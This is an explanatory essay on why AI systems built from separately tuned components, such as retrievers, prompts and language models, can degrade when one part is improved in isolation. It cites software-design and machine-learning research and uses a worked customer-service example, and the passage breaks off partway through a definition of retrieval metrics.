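# Local optimisation in AI systems assembled from separately tuned parts, and the case for testing the whole

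## What does the observation say, and which AI systems could it apply to?

In bottom-up design, designers specify individual elements in detail, link them into subsystems, and link those into larger ones until the system is complete. Top-down design starts with an overview of the whole and divides it into pieces small enough to build. Most software projects mix the two, because teams plan the whole to some degree and also reuse existing parts.

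Wikipedia's article on top-down and bottom-up approaches warns that bottom-up "organic strategies", in which a system grows from a small beginning, "may result in a tangle of elements and subsystems" that were developed separately and are "subject to local optimization as opposed to meeting a global purpose". The article gives no citation for this warning and no estimate of how often the problem occurs, so anyone who wants to apply it to AI has to find evidence elsewhere.

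The sentence also packs three claims into one line:

- **Isolation:** different people build the parts with little contact.
- **Entanglement:** the parts come to depend on one another in ways nobody planned, so that a change to one disturbs the others.
- **Local tuning:** the makers of each part improve it against a measure of that part alone.

An investigator can test these claims separately. Evidence of isolation comes from who builds each part and how often the builders talk. To test for entanglement, an engineer can swap one part and check whether the rest still works. Evidence of local tuning comes from the score used to decide whether a new version of a part ships. One claim can also be true without the others. Two teams that never speak may produce parts that fit well if somebody agreed on a good interface beforehand, and a single team may build entangled parts while tuning everything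 against one measure.

### The background in software design

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) gives the classic argument for letting people build parts separately. It lists three benefits that programmers expected from modules: separate groups can work with little communication, a group can change one module drastically without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one module at a time. Whether a design delivers these benefits depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between modules.

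Parnas showed this with two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line so that each word comes first in turn, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and the modules read the stored lines directly from memory. In the alternative, each module hides one design decision behind a short list of functions, so only one module depends on how the program stores lines. Changing the storage format therefore means rewriting every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative. Both designs are modular and both work, so division into modules alone does not prevent entanglement. Parnas remarked that the usual examples of problem systems were highly modularized programs. Isolation is safe to the extent that the interface, the declared way modules call each other, covers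 everything the other modules rely on.

The boundaries between parts often follow the organisation chart. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim now known as Conway's law. One of his examples is a research contractor that assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. This is an anecdote, and Conway put "proof" in quotation marks when he offered his general argument. In a footnote closer to the claim about local tuning, he wrote that a design group will almost never compromise its own design to meet another group's needs unless it absolutely must.

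Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) documented a case of entanglement in *Architectural Mismatch*. At Carnegie Mellon University, they tried to build Aesop, a system that generates design tools for software architects, from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools, and a mechanism for calling functions in another program. Other projects had used all four successfully, all were written in C or C++, and the team had the source code. The team planned to finish in six months, with one person-year of work. The first prototype took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was slow and hard to maintain.

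Each package had seemed to run without trouble in the team's initial tests. The problems came from assumptions that the packages' makers had built in and never written down. Three of the packages had their own event loop, the code that waits for messages and decides what runs next, and no two loops were compatible. The makers of the database had assumed that tools would work independently, so the database treated simultaneous access as a conflict and blocked it. Aesop's tools were meant to cooperate, so the team ended up writing its own transaction manager. This is one project, though the team thought it typical, and it counts against the view that good parts and a common programming language are enough to make a good system.

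Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom returned to the problem in a second article, *Architectural Mismatch* (2009). They observed that developers by then reused thousands of lines of code for every line they wrote, and they credited shared frameworks, common data standards and open-source communities with preventing many clashes. They still expected the problem to last, because few teams documented their assumptions and systems increasingly had to change their parts while running.

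### What bottom-up assembly gains

There are still good reasons to build a system from parts. A team can start testing as soon as the first part exists, long before the whole system does. It can also reuse a part that has already worked well, replace one that fails, or buy one it could not have made itself.

The last of these matters a great deal in AI. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford. They argue that modular systems would let many more people contribute, as modularity did with cars and personal computers. Engineers could also find and repair a faulty component, whereas in a single large model it isn't obvious where to look. A firm that wants an AI product will therefore usually assemble one from parts, and it needs to know how to tell whether the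 assembled system works.

### An AI system made of parts

Here, a component is any part of an AI system that someone can change on its own, such as a model, a search engine, a prompt (the written instructions a model receives), a memory store or a filter. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines a compound AI system as one that handles its tasks through several interacting components rather than a single model.

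For example, an online shop might run a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants a refund. A retriever, a component that searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, finds the shop's rules on damaged goods. A language model reads her message and those passages, then drafts a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the rules allow a refund, the model also produces a structured request to a tool, an outside program it can call, and the tool pays the money. A safety filter checks the reply before the customer sees it.

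The shop licensed the retriever from a vendor. It also fine-tuned an existing language model, meaning that engineers continued the model's training on a smaller set of examples, here past conversations with customers. Four teams look after the four components, and each team's manager judges the team by a number.

| Component | Responsible team | The team's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (bought in) | Search | Share of test questions for which the right rule is among the first five passages |
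| Language model (fine-tuned) | Modelling | Human ratings of replies drafted from hand-picked, correct passages |
| Refund tool | Payments | Share of valid requests paid in the right amount |
| Safety filter | Trust and safety | Share of harmful replies blocked, at a fixed rate of false alarms |

Each score in the table is a local metric, which measures one component by itself. A global metric measures what the whole system delivers. For the shop, this might be the share of customers whose case ends with the right decision, the right sum paid and nothing harmful in the reply.

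Lee and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. They describe a compound system $\Phi$ as a network in which component $i$ turns an input $X_i$ into an output $Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$. The settings $\Theta_i$ include numbers, such as a model's weights, and text, such as its prompt. With $N$ test queries $q_1, \dots, q_N$, and for each query some information $m_j$ about what a good answer would be, the task is to find the system that maximises the average score:

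$$\max_{\Phi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mu\big(\Phi(q_j),\, m_j\big)$$

The score $\mu$ applies only to the final answer. Each of the shop's teams solves a smaller problem, choosing $\Theta_i$ to raise a score on $Y_i$, using inputs $X_i$ that the team selected for its own test set. A gain on the smaller problem may not carry over to the larger one, because how useful $Y_i$ is depends on what the other components do with it.

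An integration test checks how components work together rather than how each works alone. For example, the shop could run the real retriever with the real model and check whether the replies follow the rules the retriever found. Software engineers have several standard ways to join and test parts, such as top down, bottom up or all at once. An end-to-end test runs the complete system, from the customer's message to the reply and the payment.

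The shop is invented, but Stoica and colleagues list a real case in which an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund, and the airline had to honour the erroneous policy. They trace such failures to poorly specified tasks, so the case shows what a wrong refund answer can cost but is not evidence of a tangle. They also note that many customer-service chatbots have several components, including one for retrieving knowledge and one for generating answers.

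### Why a learned model is not an ordinary module

Parnas's remedy relies on an interface that specifies everything other teams need to know. Nobody can write such an interface in full for a language model.

Stoica and colleagues write that a specification should provide two separate things, a statement of the task and a way to check whether a given output fulfils it. Their example of a well-behaved component is a database's query optimizer, which rearranges a search so that it runs faster. Other teams can rely on the optimizer to change only a query's speed and never its result, and a tester can check this by comparing results. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, which can leave the task unclear. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" has one answer for a flight from Italy to France and another for a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. Even after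 the user clarifies which trip they mean, the question doesn't provide a way to check the answer.

This part of the contrast is a matter of degree, since Stoica and colleagues concede that most ordinary software also has incomplete specifications and tests that cover only the common inputs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) draws a sharper distinction. It divides the contents of an AI system into symbolic artifacts, such as code and configuration files, whose behaviour an engineer can infer by reading them, and trained artifacts, such as model weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer that way. An engineer can list the lines that changed in a new version of a payment program, but with a new version of a model she can see only that billions of numbers differ, and has to run it to learn how the change affects refunds. Cesarano and Monperrus count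 prompts as symbolic artifacts, which seems generous because, although anyone can read a prompt, its effect depends on the model that receives it.

The result is a set of dependencies that no file records and no installation program enforces. Cesarano and Monperrus give three examples:

- Some fine-tuning leaves the original model untouched and stores what it learned in a small add-on called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact model on which engineers trained it.
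- Many retrievers use an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, and the search index is valid only for the embedding model that produced it.
- A prompt contains unstated expectations about the format and structure of a model's output.

Suppose the shop's vendor updates the embedding model and nobody rebuilds the index. The retriever still returns passages, but they contain rules that fit the question less well, and the assistant still writes fluent replies from them. No error message appears, and response times look normal. The Aesop team knew it had a problem because its packages would not work together without major changes. With learned components, engineers may have to infer the fault from a slow decline in answer quality.

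A bought-in model adds a further difficulty because its provider can change it without the buyer's consent. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and customers had no earlier version to return to. The test covered one narrow task on a model that is now long out of date, but a firm that had tuned its prompts and filters to the earlier behaviour would have been running a combination it had never tested.

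### Which systems the observation could cover

*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) sorts compound AI systems into four families: RAG systems, agents, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and orchestrated systems, in which a controlling program coordinates several models and tools. All four contain parts that separate teams could build and tune. The observation applies to a multimodal model when its makers train the image and language components separately and then join them.

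In an agent, a model works through a task in many steps and calls tools. The prompts, memory, skills, tools and connecting code around the model make up its harness. One company may train the model while another writes the harness, and the harness may change weekly while the model stays the same, or vice versa.

The observation barely applies to a single model that answers a question in one call, or to a neural network trained as one piece, however many layers it has. Lee and colleagues explain why. In such a network, training can trace an error in the final output back through every layer and adjust them all against one measure. A compound system contains steps, such as a web search or a call to a payment program, that this calculation cannot pass through. Tuning the parts separately is therefore easier, and a team that wants to tune them together needs other methods.

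Whether the observation applies to a system depends on how its developers are organised as well as on its architecture. Two companies could run identical assistants, one with the four teams and four scores in the table and the other with a single team that releases a change only if more customers' cases end correctly. The claims about isolation and local tuning hold for the first company and mostly fail for the second, while entanglement could affect both. Even the second company would depend on a lot of other people's work. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference collection of 48 open-source projects of the kind that AI products use and found that it drew in 11,508 further packages, about 392 million lines of code in all. Nobody coordinates the developers of all this code, so isolation at this level is almost certain. Most of it is conventional software, with version numbers and readable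 code. The harder cases are the learned components and the prompts and filters that engineers have fitted to them, where a team can raise its own score without seeing how the change affects neighbouring components.

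## When can improving one part make the whole worse?

The shop's four teams could each look after their own score and never speak to one another if one condition held: whenever a component's local score rises, the score of the whole system rises too, whatever versions of the other components are running. Write $L_i$ for the local score of component $i$, $G$ for the global score, $\Theta_i$ and $\Theta_i'$ for the component's old and new settings, and $\Theta_{-i}$ for the settings of everything else. The condition is then

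$$L_i(\Theta_i') > L_i(\Theta_i) \;\Rightarrow\; G(\Theta_i', \Theta_{-i}) > G(\Theta_i, \Theta_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } \Theta_{-i}$$

Local tuning is enough if switching any component to a version with a higher local score always raises the global score, whichever versions of the other components are in use. Each team then only has to find the one version of its component with the highest local score. Any other combination of versions can be turned into the combination of these best-scoring versions by swapping them in one at a time. Every swap raises the global score, so the teams' combination beats all the others, and they have built the best available system without testing it as a whole.

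Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, uses the example of a safe to show how much work setting each part separately can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and trying combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, opening it takes an average of fifty attempts per dial, or five hundred in all.

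The click is a perfect local score because it marks the setting that opens the safe, and because each dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other nine. Either property can be missing in an AI system. The shop's search team counts a success when the right rule is among the first five passages. If the language model mostly uses the first passage, the team can raise its score by moving rules from sixth place to fifth without improving the answers. Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the best retriever for one language model is not the best for another. Some researchers train local scores to meet the condition, but ordinary local metrics are not guaranteed to meet it.

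### Two changes at a time

Whether one change helps may depend on whether the shop has also made another. Let $S_{00}$ be the percentage of customers' cases that end correctly with neither change, $S_{10}$ the percentage with only the first, $S_{01}$ with only the second, and $S_{11}$ with both. The interaction effect is the part of the joint change that the separate effects don't add up to:

$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

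Suppose the search team wants the retriever to return whole policy pages instead of short extracts, and the modelling team wants a prompt that makes the model quote the relevant clause before it decides.

| | Old prompt | Prompt that asks for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Short extracts** | 70 | 66 |
| **Whole pages** | 64 | 80 |

With the old prompt, the model often fails to find the relevant parts of the longer text. With short extracts, the new prompt requires clauses that the extracts often omit, so the model rejects good claims. Together, the changes give the model the full text and a way to use it. The interaction effect is 80 − 64 − 66 + 70 = +20.

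Each team tests its change against the current assistant, sees the score drop and abandons the idea, so neither team alone discovers that making both changes would add ten points. For these two changes, the current assistant is a component-wise optimum, meaning that no change to a single component improves it. More single-change tests won't reveal the gain because it appears only when both changes are made together.

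The opposite can happen too. Suppose the shop pays too many refunds it doesn't owe. The modelling team tells the model to ask for a photograph of the damage, and the payments team changes the refund tool to require a signed form.

| | No form | Signed form |
|---|---|---|
| **No photograph** | 70 | 73 |
| **Photograph** | 74 | 62 |

Each measure stops some false claims and, used alone, raises the score from 70 to 74 or 73. When customers face both, so many people with valid claims give up that the score falls to 62, eight points below where it started. The interaction effect is 62 − 74 − 73 + 70 = −15.

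Rearranging the definition gives the effect of a change when the other one is already in place:

$$S_{11} - S_{01} = (S_{10} - S_{00}) + I$$

Asking for a photograph adds 4 points by itself, but it changes the score by 4 − 15 = −11 points once customers have to sign the form. A shop would avoid this loss if it released one change at a time and tested each against the current assistant. It would release the photograph request, reach 74, find that adding the form lowered the score to 62, and leave the form out. But the shop would never adopt the whole pages and the quoting prompt together this way, because it would reject whichever it tried first.

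An interaction effect does harm only if it is large enough to reverse the effect of a change. If the four scores were 70, 74, 73 and 75, the interaction effect would be −2, and each change would still help whether or not the shop had made the other. Teams could then work separately, though their combined gain would be 5 points, less than the 7 they would get by adding their separate gains.

### When parts are nearly separate

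Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its subsystems interact only weakly. He illustrated this with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach almost the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

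Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, zero for cubicles without a common wall, and at most a small number $\varepsilon$ for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

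Simon was writing about how systems behave over time, but his idea also applies to tuning them. If the interaction effect between changes to two components never exceeds $\varepsilon$ points in either direction, a change that gains more than $\varepsilon$ by itself will still be a gain after the other component changes. A smaller gain might turn into a loss. So whether teams can safely work separately depends on both the size of the gains they seek and how tightly their components are connected. An interaction of two points hardly matters when each new model adds ten, but it can turn a half-point gain into a loss. A component connected to many others may also be affected by several small interactions at once.

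Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact only weakly, were extremely rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. He credited evolution, because complex things form much faster from stable subassemblies. No comparable process has selected the combinations of model, prompt and retriever that a company puts together in a month. The shop's refund tool may well be nearly independent of the other parts, since it needs only an order number and an amount. The prompt and the language model depend on each other much more, so a company that gives them to different teams has divided the work in the wrong place.

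### Repairing one fault among several

In economics, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster studied a related problem in 1956, in which a system has several faults and only some can be repaired. They called their analysis the general theory of the second best. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, quotes Lancaster's recollection of the example he used. An economy has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Lancaster found that the government should generally set the regulated firm's price above marginal cost, even though setting it at marginal cost would make prices right in two of the three sectors. Because the other monopoly's price stays too high, pricing at marginal cost can lead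 people to buy too much from the regulated firm.

The result isn't only about prices. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from the economics. Somebody wants to maximise $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ within a limit $K(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$. At the best point,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{K_i}{K_n} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n-1$$

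where the subscripts on $F$ and $K$ mark partial derivatives, the rates at which each function changes with one variable. Now suppose an obstacle prevents the equation for $x_1$ from holding, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,K_1/K_n$ with $k \neq 1$. The best point that remains will usually violate the other equations too, because each of them acquires a correction factor that is generally not 1. The original rules for the other variables are then the wrong rules, even though it is still possible to follow them.

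Suppose the shop's bought-in retriever sometimes returns last year's refund policy and the vendor won't fix it. The safety team has noticed bad replies and set its filter to block any reply that mentions an unusual deadline. Judged alone, the filter is too strict, since it also blocks many correct replies. When a new team member relaxes it, it blocks fewer correct replies, but customers start to receive last year's deadlines because the strict setting had been compensating for the retriever's fault.

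The exception is what economists call separability, which means roughly that the best choice for some variables doesn't depend on the values of the others. This is also why the clicking safe is so easy to open. Wiens reports that economists consider separability a very restrictive assumption for an economy with thousands of products. The philosopher Schwarz notes that if the ideal value of a feature is out of reach and only values below 6 are possible, the best of these may be 2 rather than the one closest to 6. But he finds it plausible that getting as close as possible to the ideal is best when more of each valuable feature is always better. Correct refunds meet this condition, but a filter can be too strict or too lenient, and a passage can be too long or too short. The right setting for each depends on the rest of the assistant.

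A team need not understand the whole system before it fixes a fault. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey complained that critics had read the theory as requiring this. He and Lancaster had meant only to show that the rules for an ideal system are no guide to improving a non-ideal one piece by piece, so the improver needs some other evidence. The proof also assumes that small adjustments have small effects, but replacing one language model with another is not a small adjustment. Wiens suggests that the theory might apply to the performance of algorithms but leaves the work to others. For an AI system, then, the theory is a reason to doubt that a local repair must help, and only a test can show whether it does.

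### Entanglement in machine learning

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes compensating faults of this sort in a model that takes another model's output as an input. If that input has always been miscalibrated, the receiving model has probably learned to allow for it. Suppose one model always predicts deliveries two days too early, and a second has learned to add two days. If somebody corrects the first model without telling anyone, customers get dates that are two days late.

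Sculley and colleagues sum up the general problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When a model learns from many inputs, a change in one of them can alter the weight it gives to all the rest. They describe two further ways in which an improvement can backfire:

- **Ensembles.** Engineers often combine several models because the models make different mistakes. Improving one can make the combination less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more closely with those of the others.
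- **Correction cascades.** A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the output of the first. Other teams may then stack further corrections on top. In the end, improving any single model makes the system worse, a state that Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock.

The problem is worse when other teams use a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what a change will break. One remedy is to freeze a copy of the output and let those teams move to the new version after checking it, but the frozen copy goes stale and someone has to maintain several versions.

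This is testimony from people who ran large systems, and it includes no experiments or counts. Taken literally, the slogan is too strong. If every change significantly altered everything else, engineers could hardly improve a large system, yet they do. Simon's question of how strong each connection is seems more useful than the claim that everything is connected. The problem in the delivery example also has an obvious fix, which is to retrain the second model on the corrected dates.

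### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the founding study of the subject, showed that retraining doesn't always stop an improvement to one model from harming another. It treats a system as a network in which upstream models pass their output to downstream models. A self-defeating improvement is an update that makes an upstream model better by its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after engineers have retrained the downstream models to suit the new input.

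The definition assumes that teams train their models separately, and Wu and colleagues give practical reasons why teams often must. A cloud provider may own one of the models, two teams may keep their training data in different data centres, and one model may need an update every few hours while another takes far too long to retrain that often. An upstream model may also serve thousands of other models, and it isn't clear how its owners should weigh all of their requirements.

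Wu and colleagues then split the downstream model's error into parts. Let $E$ be the average error of the downstream model that the team actually trained, $E_{\text{type}}$ that of the best model of the type the team has chosen to use, and $E_{\text{any}}$ that of the best conceivable model of any type. All three models have to work from the upstream model's output. Let $E^*$ be the average error of the best conceivable solution to the downstream task, which is free of that restriction. Then

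$$
\begin{aligned}
E - E^* ={} & \underbrace{(E_{\text{any}} - E^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} \\
& + \underbrace{(E_{\text{type}} - E_{\text{any}})}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} \\
& + \underbrace{(E - E_{\text{type}})}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is always true. It is useful for diagnosis because, if an upstream update makes the downstream model worse, at least one of the three errors must have grown.

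**Upstream error** grows when the new output no longer contains what the downstream task needs. For example, an image model may get better at telling cats from dogs by making all dogs look alike in its output. A downstream model that names breeds then lacks the information it needs, and retraining it cannot bring that information back.

**Downstream approximation error** grows when the upstream output contains the needed information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Wu and colleagues describe an upstream model that places points on a plane and a downstream model that separates them into two classes with a straight line. An improved upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is then curved, so no straight line fits it well.

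**Downstream estimation error** grows when a suitable downstream model exists but the team has too little data to find it. In one illustration, the team has six training examples, which were enough to learn the simple pattern in the old output but are too few for the more complicated pattern in the new one.

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, the upstream error also includes a compatibility error. The best version of one upstream model depends on the other, so updating either can leave the pair badly matched. In one case illustrated by Wu and colleagues, the two models' mistakes cancel, and the downstream model uses this to make perfect predictions. Correcting one model's mistakes removes information that the downstream model was using. In their other case, the improved model makes exactly the same predictions as the other upstream model.

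Retraining can't repair that second kind of damage, as a small example shows. Suppose the shop receives 100 refund claims, of which 50 are valid, and runs two automatic checks. Both approve every valid claim. One wrongly approves 20 invalid claims, and the other wrongly approves 10 different ones. The shop pays only when both approve, so it decides all 100 claims correctly. Engineers then improve the weaker check so that it wrongly approves only 10 claims, but they are the same 10 that the other check wrongly approves. The shop now pays those 10 invalid claims. Because the two checks always agree, a model that receives only their verdicts can't tell those claims from valid ones.

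### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use, using KITTI, a collection of road scenes. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. An upstream model estimates each point's disparity, or how far it shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula converts the disparities into distances to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate downstream models then detect cars and pedestrians in that cloud.

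They trained the upstream model in two ways, once to minimise distance error and once to minimise disparity error, and compared both versions by disparity error. The version trained on disparity had the lower error, 1.21 against 1.28. They trained new detectors for each version, using two types of detector for each task. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes around the objects, where higher is better. The last column gives the result with the true disparities.

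| Detector | Upstream error 1.28 | Upstream error 1.21 | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detection scores fell and the fourth barely moved, though that detector's score fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when Wu and colleagues measured it on a bird's-eye view. Perfect disparities would have helped every detector a great deal. So a large improvement in the local score can improve detection, but the small improvement here made it worse.

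The car detectors probably suffered from upstream error. Distance equals a constant divided by disparity, $z = C/d$, so a small mistake $\Delta d$ in disparity produces a mistake in distance of about $(C/d^2)\,\Delta d$. Faraway objects have small disparities, so the same $\Delta d$ produces a much larger distance error for them. Training on distance therefore gives more weight to disparity mistakes at faraway points than training on disparity does. In the experiment, the disparity-trained version was better within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but worse beyond that (1.20 against roughly 1.11), and most cars are fairly far away.

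This can't explain the pedestrian results, because Wu and colleagues scored the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was more accurate. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones had become noisier. They suspected that this noise made it harder to learn to recognise pedestrians, so they trained the detectors again on nearby pedestrians only. The upstream improvement now raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. The fault was therefore in the detectors, which had failed to use the better information that the new upstream model provided about nearby pedestrians.

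The repair brought Point-RCNN's score back up to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had before any changes, while Frustum PointNet ended up above its original score. The main results give a single figure for each combination, with no range over repeated training runs, so the one-point drop for cars is weaker evidence than the seven-point drop for pedestrians. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic system, but not how often they do, because Wu and colleagues picked an update that seemed likely to cause one.

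Earlier researchers thought that improving an upstream model often helps downstream models too, but they did not estimate how often it doesn't. Wang and Machida needed such an estimate for *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*. The paper compares two policies: retraining a model whenever it falls below its own standard, and retraining only when the whole system falls below its standard. For their main calculation, they assumed that one in four successful upstream repairs makes a working downstream model fail. They chose this figure themselves because the literature offered little guidance. They found that either policy can be better, depending on the conditions.

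### Model upgrades that break tuned prompts

A much more common version of the problem has since arisen with language models. A team spends months adjusting its prompts to one model, and then the provider replaces that model with a better one.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how switching to newer language models affected Tursio, their company's search product. Tursio turns business questions into database queries and makes 33 calls to language models for an average question. Its prompts were written for GPT-4-32k and passed every test in the company's suite with that model. With the newer GPT-4.1, 98% of the tests passed, and with GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When asked for a trend "over time", it would leave out the command to sort by date, which the older model had added without being told to. OpenAI warned in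 its guide to GPT-4.1 that "existing prompts optimized for other models may not immediately work with this model". The company could not keep using GPT-4-32k for long, because OpenAI had announced that it would shut that model down.

Part of this drop was almost inevitable, because the company had adjusted its prompts until every test passed, so the score could not rise any further. The drop was also temporary, and GPT-4.1 passed all the tests after the team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples. By Wu and colleagues' definition, this was not a self-defeating improvement, since adapting the downstream part fixed the problem. The fix still took a lot of work, and without the test suite customers might have found the errors first.

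A larger experiment comes from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Engineers often use a language model to grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Yu and colleagues kept the grading prompts fixed, changed only the model, and counted how often the grade matched a human's exactly. One prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a grade directly. The other, EXAM, has the model check the passage against a list of questions and derives the grade from the results. Their figures for one upgrade and one set of queries fit the same layout as the shop's:

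| | EXAM prompt | UMBRELA prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 38.95% | 55.80% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 45.06% | 35.63% |

A team that starts with GPT-4o Mini and EXAM scores 38.95. Upgrading only the model raises the score to 45.06, and switching only the prompt raises it to 55.80, but doing both lowers it to 35.63. The interaction effect, which is the combined change minus the sum of the two separate changes, is about −26 points. On the other set of queries, it is about −23.

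Other upgrades improved accuracy. It rose with every new version of Gemini Flash Lite for both prompts, and Llama also improved steadily. Yu and colleagues found no consistent evidence that newer models grade better or worse under a fixed prompt, but the averages hid many changes in individual cases. When Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, its accuracy with UMBRELA rose, yet the newer version got 5.7% of cases wrong that the older one had got right. Small updates tended to introduce fewer new errors, and the figure was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Because the prompts stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show which of these errors a better prompt would have fixed.

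*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) comes closer to estimating how common such losses are. It covers updates among three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and scores accuracy separately for each requirement that a prompt's output should meet. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Requirements that the prompt did not state were the most fragile. Accuracy fell by more than 20% in an update for 5.9% of them, almost twice the share for stated requirements. After one minor GPT-4o update, the model was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. These losses resemble the ones at Carnegie Mellon, where packages conflicted because of assumptions that nobody had written down, but here the people who wrote the prompts may never have known they were relying on the model's default behaviour.

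Prompts also vary in how closely they are tied to one model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a trial that gave each of eleven models the prompts tuned for the others. These borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the model's ordinary performance, so tuning for one model was mostly useless or slightly harmful for another. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), however, prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 also usually beat the starting prompts on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, though by less, and in a few cases did worse. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut the examples in prompts down to a minimum. Most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but one made for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the five it was tried on.

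The content of the prompt may explain some of this. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for sorting a busy chat into its separate conversations. Prompts with instructions tuned for Qwen3.5-9B generally helped Gemma-4-12B too, but when the tuning had changed how the prompt laid out the chat, most of the resulting prompts did worse on Gemma than the untuned original. This is only one task and one pair of models, but advice about a task plausibly transfers better than a format that happened to suit one model. Even if a transferred prompt beats an untuned one, that may not be enough for a company upgrading its model, which needs the new combination to be at least as good as the old one.

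If a team could predict which cases an upgrade will break, it could check only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports an attempt to make such predictions on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to an answer worked better. No single signal worked everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best one. A shop that upgrades its model therefore can't check only the new model's low-confidence replies and assume that the rest are as good as before.

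## Does a better retriever give better answers?

RAG is the best-measured test of local tuning in AI. Different people usually build the retriever and the language model, and search engineers had standard scores for retrievers long before anyone connected a retriever to a language model. If those scores met the condition for safe local tuning, switching to a higher-scoring retriever would improve the answers no matter which language model wrote them. Several research groups have tested this by changing the retrieval stage and scoring the final answers.

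### What retrieval scores measure

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she can get a refund for a broken kettle, how long she has to claim, and who pays the return postage. A full answer needs three separate facts, which researchers call nuggets. The shop has four relevant passages. Three of them say only that damaged goods qualify for a refund, and the fourth gives both the deadline and the postage rule. Two retrievers return three passages each:

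| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| First passage | Damaged goods qualify | Damaged goods qualify |
| Second passage | Damaged goods qualify | Irrelevant |
| Third passage | Damaged goods qualify | Deadline and postage |
| **Recall** | 75% | 50% |
| **NDCG** | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Nugget coverage** | 33% | 100% |
| **α-nDCG** | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Recall is the share of all relevant passages that the retriever found. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also depends on their order. If $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance grade of the passage in position $i$, then

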